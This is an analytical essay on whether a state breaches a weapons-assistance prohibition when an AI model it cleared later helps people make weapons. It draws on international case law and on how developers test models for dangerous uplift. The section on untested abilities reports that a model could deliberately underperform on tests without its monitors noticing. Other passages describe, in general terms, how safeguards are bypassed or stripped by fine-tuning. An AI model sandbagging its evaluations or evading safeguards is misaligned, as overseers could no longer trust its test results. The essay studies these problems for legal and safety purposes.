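# State responsibility when an AI model cleared as safe is later found to help people make weapons

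## The question and the law it starts from

State responsibility is the part of international law that determines when a state has broken a duty it owes to other states, and what it must do afterwards. Its main text is the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments largely accept them as customary law, which binds states through general practice without requiring them to sign anything.

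Governments have begun to test AI models for dangerous abilities, which raises a question the Commission did not face in 2001. The tests look for *uplift*, which is how much more able a person is to make or use a weapon with an AI model than without it. A *clearance* is a finding by a state, or by a body it relies on, that a model gives no prohibited uplift and may be released. Clearances can be wrong, because tests miss things and because models change after release. Suppose a state has accepted a *weapons-assistance prohibition*, a rule binding states not to give, or not to allow, AI help with weapons of mass destruction or serious cyberattacks. It clears a model in good faith, and months later the model turns out to help people make weapons. Has the state broken the prohibition, and if so, since when?

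### The case of State A and model M

In a hypothetical case, State A has accepted a prohibition on weapons assistance. It runs a test institute, a government body that must clear any advanced model before a company may release it. A private company in State A has built model M.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The institute tests M, finds no prohibited uplift and clears it. |
| 1 April | The company releases M as a *hosted model*: M runs on the company's own computers, so the company can cut off access. |
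| 15 September | The institute receives an outside report that M, in combination with a new tool, lets novices complete a weapons step they could not complete before. |
| 10 October | A user in State B gets this help from M. |
| 12 October | The institute confirms the report. |
| 20 October | Access to M ends. |

Nobody in the government of State A wanted a weapon made, and nobody hid a test result. The institute took 27 days to confirm the report, and the user in State B got the help on day 25. Another eight days went by before access ended. Whether 27 days is quick or slow depends on facts the case leaves open, such as how credible the report looked, how hard it is to test the weapons step safely, and whether the institute could have restricted M while still checking. The case also leaves open how thorough the March tests were.

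It helps State A that the company did not publish M's trained parameters. Publishing them would have made M an *open-weight model*, with copies on computers around the world that nobody could have recalled on 20 October.

### Attribution and breach

Under Article 2 of the *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct that counts as its own breaches one of its international obligations. Conduct includes omissions, so State A can commit a wrongful act by clearing M on 1 March or by failing to act after 15 September. According to the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with comments*, responsibility "results exclusively from a wrongful act contrary to international law". If State A breached no obligation, it owes State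 B nothing under this body of law, however bad the consequences of the help that the user got.

The rules of *attribution* determine whether an act counts as an act of the state. The institute is a government body, so its clearance of M and its delay both count as acts of State A. The same would be true of a private laboratory if State A had given it the legal power to approve models. The company, however, acts for itself unless the state directs or controls it, and the user in State B has no connection to State A. A claim against State A therefore has to rest on what its own officials did, or failed to do, about M.

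A harder question about attribution is whether a fully autonomous AI system could itself count as an organ of the state. Rohit Gupta argues in *Who Let the Bots Out* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that the Articles presuppose human conduct throughout, and that treating a machine as an organ would require new law. State A's case does not depend on the answer, because human officials cleared M and decided how fast to react.

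To assess the second element, breach, lawyers distinguish between primary and secondary rules. Primary rules set out what states must or must not do, and secondary rules govern what follows when a state breaks one. In a lending library, "Return the book within three weeks" is a primary rule. The rules on who counts as the borrower when a child uses a parent's card, and on what the borrower owes for a late book, are secondary. The Articles on State Responsibility contain only secondary rules, so one needs the text of the prohibition to find out whether State A was allowed to clear M.

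The secondary rules of state responsibility contain no general requirement that the state meant harm or was careless. In that sense it is a regime without fault, as writers often describe it, or "fault-agnostic", as Gupta calls it. Good faith can still help a state, because a primary rule can make care or knowledge part of the duty, and then a careful or ignorant state has not broken it. Most of the disagreement about State A is over what kind of primary rule a weapons-assistance prohibition is or should be.

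### Effort, outcome and care

An *obligation of conduct* is a duty to make a proper effort. It is breached by making too little effort, not merely by failing to achieve the intended result. A doctor, for example, owes a patient competent treatment and does not breach that duty just because the patient dies.

An *obligation of result* is a duty to bring about or avoid a stated outcome, and a state breaks it when the outcome is not as required. A bakery that promises a cake without nuts breaks its promise if the cake contains nuts, even if the staff scrubbed the kitchen and had a good laboratory test the flour.

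*Due diligence* is the standard of care for judging an obligation of conduct, and it varies with the risk, the state's means and current knowledge. A driving speed that is safe on an empty motorway, for example, can be reckless outside a school. State A is wealthy and has its own test institute, so it has to do more than a state without those means. But it is fair to judge its March tests by what testers knew in March, when the tool that made M dangerous did not yet exist.

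Gupta expects states to rely on this flexibility. They may argue that they made their best efforts, or that nobody can foresee what an opaque system will do. He thinks these arguments will probably succeed, though a state would at least have to show that it had domestic regulation. State A easily meets that minimum, which suggests that the minimum is low.

*Constructive knowledge* is what a state would have known if it had looked with proper care, and the law treats the state as if it did know. A landlord who leaves his tenants' letters about a smell of gas unopened cannot plead ignorance after an explosion. In the case of model M, the concept applies to the 27 days between 15 September and 12 October, when the institute had a report but had not yet confirmed it. State A knew of an allegation during that time, but the law may treat it as having known more, depending on how long a careful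 institute would have taken to check the report.

Boutin argues in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that a state can also incur responsibility before an AI system is deployed, when it develops or buys the system without ensuring that the system complies with the state's obligations. She writes about systems that armed forces use, but notes that many of her arguments apply more widely. Applied to State A, her argument would mean that a breach could have occurred as early as the clearance on 1 March. This analogy is contestable because State A neither built M nor meant to use it.

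### Where a weapons-assistance prohibition stands

As of late November 2026, no treaty specifically on AI help with making weapons appears to be in force. State A's prohibition is an assumption, and any real state would face a mix of older law and newer proposals.

The older law includes the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. In differing words, these treaties restrict helping others get these weapons, and none mentions AI. No comparable treaty covers cyber weapons. States also have a general duty under existing law not to knowingly let their territory be used for acts against the rights of other states, and a related duty to prevent harm across borders. Gupta would apply both duties to AI systems. He concedes a gap, though, because lawyers largely define transboundary harm by its physical consequences,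 and that definition may not cover a paralysed banking system, though it fits a poisoned reservoir well.

Among the proposals, the Global Call for AI Red Lines has drawn the widest support. More than 200 prominent people, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, and more than 50 organisations launched it on 22 September 2025. They urged governments to reach an international political agreement on limits for AI by the end of 2026. Blog Watch's *AI red lines* lists help with developing weapons of mass destruction among the call's example limits. The deadline is now weeks away and no agreement is in sight. Even if governments reached a political agreement, it would not have the force of a treaty.

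The draft wording closest to a prohibition on weapons assistance comes from IDAIS, a series of meetings between AI researchers from China and Western countries. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* says that no AI system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". This is a test of uplift, and "substantially" sets the threshold. Because the wording describes an outcome and not the effort a state must make, a treaty that copied it would seem to impose an obligation of result. But the wording is about AI systems, so negotiators would still have to specify who must ensure that the systems comply and by what means, and State A's case depends on those terms.

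Governments have moved more cautiously. The White House accord of September 2026 between President Trump and leading AI companies is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would break no law, and it creates no duty between states. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the United States and China agreed the same month to hold a regular dialogue on AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and to open a channel for communicating about serious incidents. It was unclear which incidents would qualify, or what each side would tell the other.

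Part of the plan had become more concrete by November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the 10th that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not say whether the incident channel was working yet, as VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted.

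Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough. Bessent afterwards told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA reported that no written statement included this agreement. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

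None of this obliges either country to stop a model from helping someone make weapons, but it could matter indirectly. If the two leading AI powers exchange testing methods, those methods become part of the current knowledge a court would use to judge a state's diligence. A working incident channel is also one way a warning like the one of 15 September could reach a government.

The Geneva conference that ended on 21 November reviewed the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its topic was autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, and a chatbot that coaches a novice through a step in making a weapon is not one. The outcome still shows how far governments will currently go on binding rules for AI. Seven countries had proposed negotiations on a rule book. The conference decides by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal, and activists blamed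 Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. Delegates agreed to give government experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. A binding protocol remains possible. In a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

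The talks on the Biological Weapons Convention are closer to State A's problem. A working group of the member states is in the last months of a four-year process and is due to make recommendations to a review conference in 2027. Its seven topics, listed in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), include compliance, verification and scientific developments, but none is a rule on AI models.

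By the end of the August session, 93.5 per cent of the draft was highlighted in green or yellow, with green marking agreed passages, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But the Italian ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, warned the same meeting that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Only five working days remain, from 7 to 11 December, according to the calendar of the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reported that states were still deeply divided over transfer controls after August. Some want easier access to materials, technology and expertise for peaceful purposes, while others want to keep their right to refuse transfers. A ban on AI weapons assistance would probably face the same dispute, since AI models supply expertise.

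AI has come up in these talks mainly as a possible verification tool. CBW Events noted that the United States held a side event in December 2025 on its president's proposal to use AI in verifying the convention, and that many aspects were unresolved. If the working group agrees in December, the convention already has 189 states parties, by CBW Events' count, that could put the result into effect. A dedicated AI treaty would start with no members.

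Few governments have an institute like State A's. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, including the European Union. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models there have the power to act on what they find. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally requires developers to have a model evaluated. Prohibitions across the twenty cover what a person does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system is able to do, so enforcement, in the paper's words, "waits on harm". The paper is a working draft and leaves out the United States and China, where companies build most of the strongest models. Even so, a government that can hold a model back until it passes a test is well ahead of common practice. This makes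 State A a favourable defendant, whereas a state with weaker institutions might never have had a clearance to defend.

### The three views and the date of the breach

There is no agreed text, so lawyers can give three main answers about State A. The first is that a state that took proper care is not in breach, even if the model it cleared proves dangerous. The second is that the dangerous model is itself the breach, whatever the state believed about it. The third is that the breach begins when the state should know of the danger and does not act.

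The consequences for State A depend on the timing of its conduct, because under Article 13 of the Articles a state can only breach an obligation that binds it at the time. If the prohibition took effect for State A on 1 June, it would cover a failure to act on the September report but not a careless clearance in March.

The date also determines what State A owes. As Boutin explains, a responsible state must stop the wrongful conduct, offer guarantees that it will not happen again, and make reparation. The duty to stop matters only while the breach continues, here until 20 October at the latest. Reparation covers the injury that the wrongful act caused. If State A was already in breach by, say, 25 September, because a careful institute would have checked the report and restricted M within ten days, then the user got help on 10 October during the breach, and State B can claim for the injury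 that resulted. If the breach began only with the confirmation on 12 October, the user already had the help two days before State A did anything wrong. State B could then complain only about the eight-day delay that followed, and would have to identify an injury that the delay caused.

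## How a model that passed its tests turns out to be dangerous

State A's institute cleared model M on 1 March, and on 10 October M helped a user with a step in making a weapon. Broadly, this can happen in two ways. In cases of *latent danger*, the model had the dangerous ability from the start and the tests missed it. In cases of *later-arising danger*, something that happened after the clearance, such as an update or a new tool, made the model dangerous. M's case is later-arising, because the tool that made it dangerous came out after the March tests.

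The distinction determines which of State A's conduct State B can challenge. If the danger was latent, the clearance was mistaken on the day the institute gave it, and State B can challenge the March tests. The clearance may have been correct if the danger arose later, and State B then has to look at how State A monitored M after release. In practice it can be hard to tell which of the two happened, and explaining why requires describing what the tests consist of.

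### What a clearance rests on

Testers usually begin with question sets, which are cheap to run and easy to score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report the maker of ChatGPT published with its Astra model in September, includes 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. The questions come from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks. The model gets credit for a question only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. Astra scored 55.8 per cent, compared with an average of 22.1 per cent for the 36 virologists who took SecureBio's test.

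A score like that shows that a model can answer questions most virologists get wrong, but it is much weaker evidence of whether a beginner could use the answers in a laboratory, so testers also work with people. In red-teaming, specialists try to draw dangerous help out of the model and judge how good it is. In an uplift trial, one group works with the model and a control group works without it, and the difference in their results is the measured uplift. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one such trial by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only basic internet resources and some with a version of Claude without its safeguards. The trial did not test whether anyone could have carried out the plans. In July 2025 the institute listed no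 uplift trials for six other developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

Testers also try to get past a model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add *classifiers*, smaller automated systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers. For Astra, OpenAI reports results by "attacker budget", the number of attempts allowed. With a budget of 20, for instance, the model passes only if all 20 attempts fail to get unsafe help.

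Many models do not get every kind of test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the company ran only automated tests for chemical and biological risk, with no red-teaming or uplift trial. Its reason was that Opus 5 does not exceed the capabilities of a stronger model, Mythos 5. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it makes the finding depend on a comparison between the two models that was not straightforward. On the automated biology tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic also gave both models a 24-hour protein-design project with a budget of $10,000. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, while Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one run and none in the other. Three runs are thin evidence, but they suggest that short tests can miss a large difference in what models can do over a day. The short tests missed a weakness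 in this case, but they could also miss a strength.

### What a negative test can prove

Suppose the March testers made 30 independent attempts to get M's help with a weapons step, and all 30 failed. M might still help with that step some of the time. If each attempt had a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance of all 30 failing would be 0.9 to the power of 30, so M would pass this test about 4 per cent of the time.

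At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the highest success rate *p* consistent with *n* failures in *n* attempts is the solution to (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. This is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If all 30 attempts fail, the upper limit is about 10 per cent. To lower it to 1 per cent, the institute would need about 300 attempts with no successes.

Even a 1 per cent success rate may be too high, because someone who can try 100 times at that rate has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A regulator therefore learns more from results broken down by attacker budget than from an average. The rule also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble later use. Thirty rewordings of one request by one tester are closer to one attempt than to thirty. Testing in March, however extensive, also cannot establish a limit on what people will do with a tool that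 comes out in August.

Trials with people have the same problem, because they are expensive and therefore small. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe their trial as the largest of its kind. They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory. The tasks modelled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a type of virus that does not cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to have access to the leading AI models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and 76 to have only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three core tasks, which was the trial's main measure.

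This result appears to show no uplift, but only nine people succeeded in total, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead of the internet group. The researchers had planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. They calculate that, at the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

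After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this sort, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes AI making novices about a quarter less likely to succeed and making them more than two and a half times as likely. They put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5 per cent.

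Other results suggest the same thing, but not conclusively. People with AI did better at growing cells (68.8 against 55.3 per cent), and more of them reached 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial therefore neither shows uplift nor rules it out, though it makes a very large average effect unlikely for these models and novices. This makes it hard to apply a legal test that depends on the word "substantially", like the one in the IDAIS statement. Lawyers for the two states could accurately cite the trial for opposing positions, State A using the 5.2 per cent figure and State B the 2.62 figure.

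The result is also becoming dated, because the participants used models from the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case. Evidence from studies with people is uneven for newer models. Anthropic ran no uplift trial on Opus 5. OpenAI's report on Astra refers to earlier laboratory studies and says that further ones may change the model's rating. According to MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the public evidence, Anthropic ran several evaluations with people before releasing Mythos 5.1 in September. Those evaluations tested whether the model could replace rare experts in a well-resourced team, so they do not update the result for novices.

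### Abilities that testers do not draw out

Tests can miss a dangerous ability because their samples are too small. They can also miss it because testers prompt the model badly, stop too early or lack the right tools. OpenAI calls its own evaluations "a lower bound on potential capabilities" for the second reason. Anthropic describes getting the most scientific help out of a model as "a challenging and error-prone process even for expert researchers".

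Refusals make a model's abilities even harder to measure. One of OpenAI's question sets covers practical laboratory know-how that people rarely write down, and experts as a group score 80 per cent on it. Astra scored 63 per cent, but it had declined to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90 per cent. The true figure lies somewhere between the two, and an institute that looked only at the first score would have recorded a pass.

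Developers can avoid this problem by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the safeguards. A state institute can do so only if the company supplies that version. State B would naturally ask whether the institute requested it for the March tests and, if the company refused, what the institute did.

A model could also do badly on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without its monitors noticing. The experiments pushed the model to evade monitoring, so they are not evidence that Astra does this unprompted. But a low score with no alarm from the monitors is now weaker evidence of safety.

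### From "no uplift found" to "cannot rule it out"

Developers have responded to these limits by claiming less. They did so at different times for novices and for experts, because they set separate thresholds for the two groups.

| Developer | Threshold | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1 | Significant help for people with a basic technical background to make and use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
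| Anthropic | CB-2 | Standing in for the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind |
| OpenAI | High | Meaningful help for novices in creating known severe threats |
| OpenAI | Critical | Help that lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or a model that completes the whole engineering process without people |

In May 2025, Anthropic stopped claiming that its models gave novices "no uplift". Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reported that the company could not rule out uplift at the level that calls for its stricter protections, so Anthropic released the model with those protections, which it called a precautionary decision. It now treats newer models the same way. For Opus 5, Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model crosses the CB-1 threshold, and it assumes that the model does.

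OpenAI reasons similarly about Astra. The model scored above OpenAI's threshold on three of the four tests for the High level, so the company treats it as High "precautionarily". It adds that two of those tests may have become too easy to be informative.

For people who already have expertise, the change is more recent. In its September report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic writes that its 2025 models were "well below" the point where they could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It says the evidence for today's models "is no longer certain". A month earlier, Anthropic had made a stronger claim in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which says the company's assessments show that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious user "significant uplift", meaning abilities that person could not find anywhere else.

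Neither company says its latest models cross the higher biological threshold, but those findings depend on where the companies set it. OpenAI concludes that Astra is below Critical because it did not reach the cutoff on any of the four tests the company now uses for that level. Three of those tests are new, and OpenAI describes their cutoffs as preliminary and difficult to set. Anthropic has changed the wording of its threshold, CB-2, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The older version was about helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the newer version requires that the model could replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but on a plain reading the new threshold is harder to meet. A state that had adopted CB-2 as its own threshold would have to decide which version its clearance referred to.

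In cybersecurity, OpenAI says that Astra meets its Critical threshold, rather than only that it cannot rule this out. The threshold covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI still released Astra, with stronger safeguards.

A clearance therefore has to specify the safeguards as well as the model. State A's institute found no prohibited uplift from M, but the companies that make the strongest models of 2026 would not say that about the model alone. They say that the model together with its safeguards is safe enough to release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model under two names, with different levels of safeguards. A state could reasonably clear Fable 5.1 for the public and refuse to clear Mythos 5.1.

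### How danger arises after clearance

If a clearance depends on safeguards, anything that later weakens them can undo it, and the simplest way this happens is through an update. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its classifiers blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. In August 2026 the company narrowed this filter, which then diverted about 85 per cent fewer biology questions in the company's tests. Anthropic says it checked that the new filter still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, and nothing suggests that the change made Fable 5 dangerous. But if a government had cleared the launch version, its clearance would have covered a filter that was no longer in use. Danger caused by such an update clearly arises after the clearance. It is also fairly easy to prove, because someone can run the same request on the old and new versions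 if the company has kept both.

Dangers that come from new tools are harder to classify. In the laboratory trial, the AI models often produced wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which held novices back. Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology systems released since then make far fewer errors of this kind. Someone who combined such a system with a general model might get past the point where the trial's participants got stuck, even if the general model had not changed. The danger is later-arising if the tool came out after the clearance, as with model M, and latent if the tool was already on the market and the testers did not think to try it.

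Bypassed safeguards raise the same difficulty. People get round safeguards by, for example, hiding the purpose of a request or moving to a model with weaker protection. On the day of clearance, the model already had the ability that the safeguard was meant to block, and the institute may well have known this and relied on the safeguard. The danger was latent if a method that testers already knew would have worked that day, and later-arising if someone invented the bypass afterwards. Rerunning the old version does not settle which it was, because a new method will often work on the old version too. The answer depends on whether a competent tester could have found the method at the time, and experts can disagree about that for years.

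Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model and enough skill can train it further to remove its refusals or add knowledge. This can make the model dangerous after it has been cleared, but the possibility is obvious beforehand. An institute can test for part of this risk by examining a version without refusals. If that version already gives dangerous help, the institute can hardly claim to be surprised when someone else produces the same thing.

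Keeping a model on the company's own computers prevents this kind of alteration, but it doesn't stop people from copying some of what the model can do. In *distillation*, a developer trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies of doing this to Claude on a huge scale without permission, and says its own research found that distilled models can help people gain dangerous abilities but lack the original's safeguards. These are one company's claims about its competitors. If they are right, a cleared model can help produce a dangerous one that State A never tested, made by a company it may have no power over.

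### Evidence that appears only after release

The September report also shows what a provider can learn once people use a model. It describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for biology that could support weapons development, though most of the work also had possible medical uses. Two cases involved research on making viruses more dangerous, one involved how a family of viruses evades the immune system, and two involved toxins and venoms. The users hid their locations because Anthropic does not offer its service in their countries.

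The amount of help Claude gave varied widely. In the bird flu case, classifiers limited the researcher to two of Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help to be mainly clerical. In another case, Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. The classifier did little to hinder the two toxin projects, because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons, and these were trained scientists working on new compounds. It could have passed a pre-release test perfectly and still missed both projects.

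Anthropic does not claim that any of these people built a weapon. It writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm," and says that the cases are not evidence of imminent threats. It also did not use a control group to measure how much Claude helped, so nobody knows how far the researchers would have got without it. None of the five cases involved Fable or Mythos models. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account because it withholds the names of the institutions, countries and biological agents.

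Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, called the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. That goes further than Anthropic's own wording. It may matter more to a court that Anthropic passed its findings to government authorities in at least one of the cases, because a state that receives such a warning can no longer rely only on the tests it ran before release.

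There may not yet be a public case of a developer formally raising a model's risk rating after release. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, but it did so before releasing the model. The nearest example is from February 2026, when Anthropic reported on newly developed tests of Opus 4.6 and of Opus 4.5, which was already on the market. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that in some settings where the models operate a computer, both were more open to misuse than expected and gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. If Opus 4.5 had not changed since its release, it already had the weakness then, undetected.

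## First view: a state that took proper care is not in breach

The first view treats a weapons-assistance prohibition as an obligation of conduct. On this view, State A promised to make a proper effort to stop AI models from helping people make weapons, and a court should judge that effort by what State A could have known at the time. The view starts from the limits State A faced. Its government did not build M and could not watch every conversation the company's customers had with it, and its institute could not have tested M in March with a tool that did not exist yet.

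The main argument for this view is that a government cannot fully control whether a cleared model helps someone make a weapon. It decides what its laws require, how many testers it employs and what powers they have. But it does not decide what users type into M, and it cannot prove that M lacks an ability that no known test brings out. It therefore could not be sure of keeping a promise that no cleared model would ever help make a weapon, and the more careful governments might refuse to sign a treaty that required that promise.

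Another argument for this view is that it encourages states to keep testing released models. If finding that a released model is dangerous were enough to prove a breach, every follow-up test would be a legal risk for the government that ordered it, and some governments would stop testing. Under a duty of effort, a state that keeps testing improves its legal position even if it finds something alarming.

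International courts have read comparable duties this way for years, in cases about paper mills, deep-sea mining and greenhouse gases. No international court appears to have ruled on the clearance of an AI model, so applying these cases to M is an argument by analogy.

### Pulp Mills and the duty to keep watching

The International Court of Justice (2010) set out much of the standard in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*. Uruguay had approved a large pulp mill, run by a private company called Botnia, on a river it shares with Argentina. Argentina argued that a 1975 treaty between the two countries imposed an obligation of result, so that pollution from the mill would itself be a breach. Uruguay answered that the treaty required only a proper effort to prevent pollution.

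The Court agreed with Uruguay on this point. The treaty told each country to prevent pollution by adopting suitable rules and measures, and the judges held that a duty to adopt and enforce such measures is an obligation of conduct. As well as adopting suitable rules, the state has to show "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", which includes monitoring what private operators do.

The judges then said that if a project may do significant harm across a border, someone must assess its effects beforehand, and a state that approves it without an assessment has not exercised due diligence. General international law does not specify what the assessment must contain, so each state decides that for itself, taking account of the project's size and likely harm. Once the project is running, the state must keep monitoring its effects, if necessary for as long as the project lasts. The Court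 rejected Argentina's pollution claims but still told Uruguay that it had to keep monitoring the mill. State A would therefore have met only part of its duty even if its test in March had been excellent.

Argentina lost its pollution claim largely for lack of evidence. By eleven votes to three, the Court found that Uruguay had not breached its duties to protect the river. It saw "no conclusive evidence" that Uruguay had been careless or that the mill had done harm. One measurement in January 2008 put chlorinated compounds in the mill's waste water at 13 milligrams per litre, more than twice the limit of 6. The judges did not count this as a breach because they had no convincing evidence that it was more than an isolated episode.

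Argentina did win on one point. The Court found, by thirteen votes to one, that Uruguay had breached its duties to notify and negotiate. Construction had begun before the negotiations ended. The only remedy was the Court's declaration of the breach. *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law*, a commentary from the European Society of International Law, notes that the Court did not hold that a procedural failure necessarily breaches the duty to prevent harm. If a weapons-assistance prohibition also required State A to warn other governments about risky models, State A could breach that duty and still have cleared M lawfully.

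### A state that vouches for a company

An opinion from the following year fits State A's position more closely. A company needs a state to sponsor it before it can mine the deep seabed beyond national waters. By sponsoring the company, the state vouches for a private project, much as the institute vouched for M. The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) advised on how far a sponsoring state is responsible for what the company does.

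The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives sponsoring states a "responsibility to ensure" that their companies follow the rules. In ITLOS's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), the Chamber read this as a duty "to deploy adequate means, to exercise best possible efforts, to do the utmost". It explained that treaties often use "ensure" as a middle course, because it would be unreasonable to hold a state liable for every violation by people under its jurisdiction but unsatisfactory to excuse the state simply because private conduct is not its own. The French and Spanish versions support this reading, since their verbs are closer to "watch over". The Chamber expressly ruled out strict liability, meaning liability without fault.

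State A could cite this opinion even if the prohibition said that states "shall ensure" that no AI model helps anyone make a weapon. State B could fairly reply that the Chamber's reading was easier to reach because the Convention on the Law of the Sea also exempts a sponsoring state from liability for a company's failures if the state has taken "all necessary and appropriate measures". A ban on weapons assistance might not include such a clause.

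The Chamber confirmed that due diligence is "a variable concept" that changes with scientific knowledge and with the risk. It added that a state that disregards "plausible indications of potential risks" has not exercised due diligence, even if the evidence is too incomplete to prove the danger. This weakens the position of a government that relies on "no uplift found" from a small trial. If M answered difficult virology questions well in March and the trial was too small to rule out a large effect, the institute had an indication of risk that it needed to follow up.

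The full tribunal later took the same approach to countries whose fishing boats operate in other states' waters. *Request for Advisory Opinion by SRFC* again describes the standard as varying with the circumstances.

The Chamber listed several duties that sponsoring states owe directly, including the duty to apply a precautionary approach, and the exemption clause does not cover breaches of these duties. An AI treaty could similarly make pre-release testing a direct duty. A state that cleared a model without testing it would then be in breach, however diligent it had been in other respects.

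### Stricter care for graver risks

Two advisory opinions on climate change have since raised the standard of care for very serious harm. In May 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that states must take all necessary measures to prevent, reduce and control marine pollution from greenhouse gas emissions. It classed this as an obligation of conduct, but held that the due diligence required is stringent because the best available science indicates a high risk of serious and irreversible harm. It required even greater care where the pollution affects other states.

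In July 2025 the International Court of Justice took a similar position. It found that customary law obliges every state to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that the standard of due diligence is again stringent. It said the relevant factors include current scientific information, international standards, risk assessments and each state's means. It also held that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private companies' emissions, even though those emissions are not acts of the state. Advisory opinions like this one are not binding, but courts and governments give them a lot of weight.

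A released pathogen can also do serious and irreversible harm, so there is a good argument that State A owed a stringent standard of care. The analogy is weaker on the evidence, because the climate opinions rest on decades of research that governments have formally accepted, while the evidence on how much AI helps novices is still inconclusive. The gravity of the harm is a reason for State A to be very careful, but it does not settle which tests a very careful state would run.

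### Whether the standard carries over to AI

Due diligence has legal force only as part of a specific duty, and that duty determines what it requires, so these decisions do not establish a general duty on states to be careful. In the Bosnia genocide case of 2007, the International Court of Justice warned that the content of a duty to prevent varies from one treaty to another. A lawyer assessing M therefore has to start with the prohibition that State A accepted and work out how much care it requires, rather than simply apply the standard for pulp mills.

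Careful behaviour by governments also does not prove that the law requires it. In 2016 the US State Department's legal adviser, Brian Egan, described how the United States trains its military partners and monitors their use of American assistance. He rejected the broad reading of the Geneva Conventions that would make all such steps compulsory, and said that the United States promotes compliance generally as a matter of policy. Governments that set up AI test institutes could likewise say that they test as a matter of policy. Until they say that they test because international law requires it, their practice is weak evidence of a legal duty to test.

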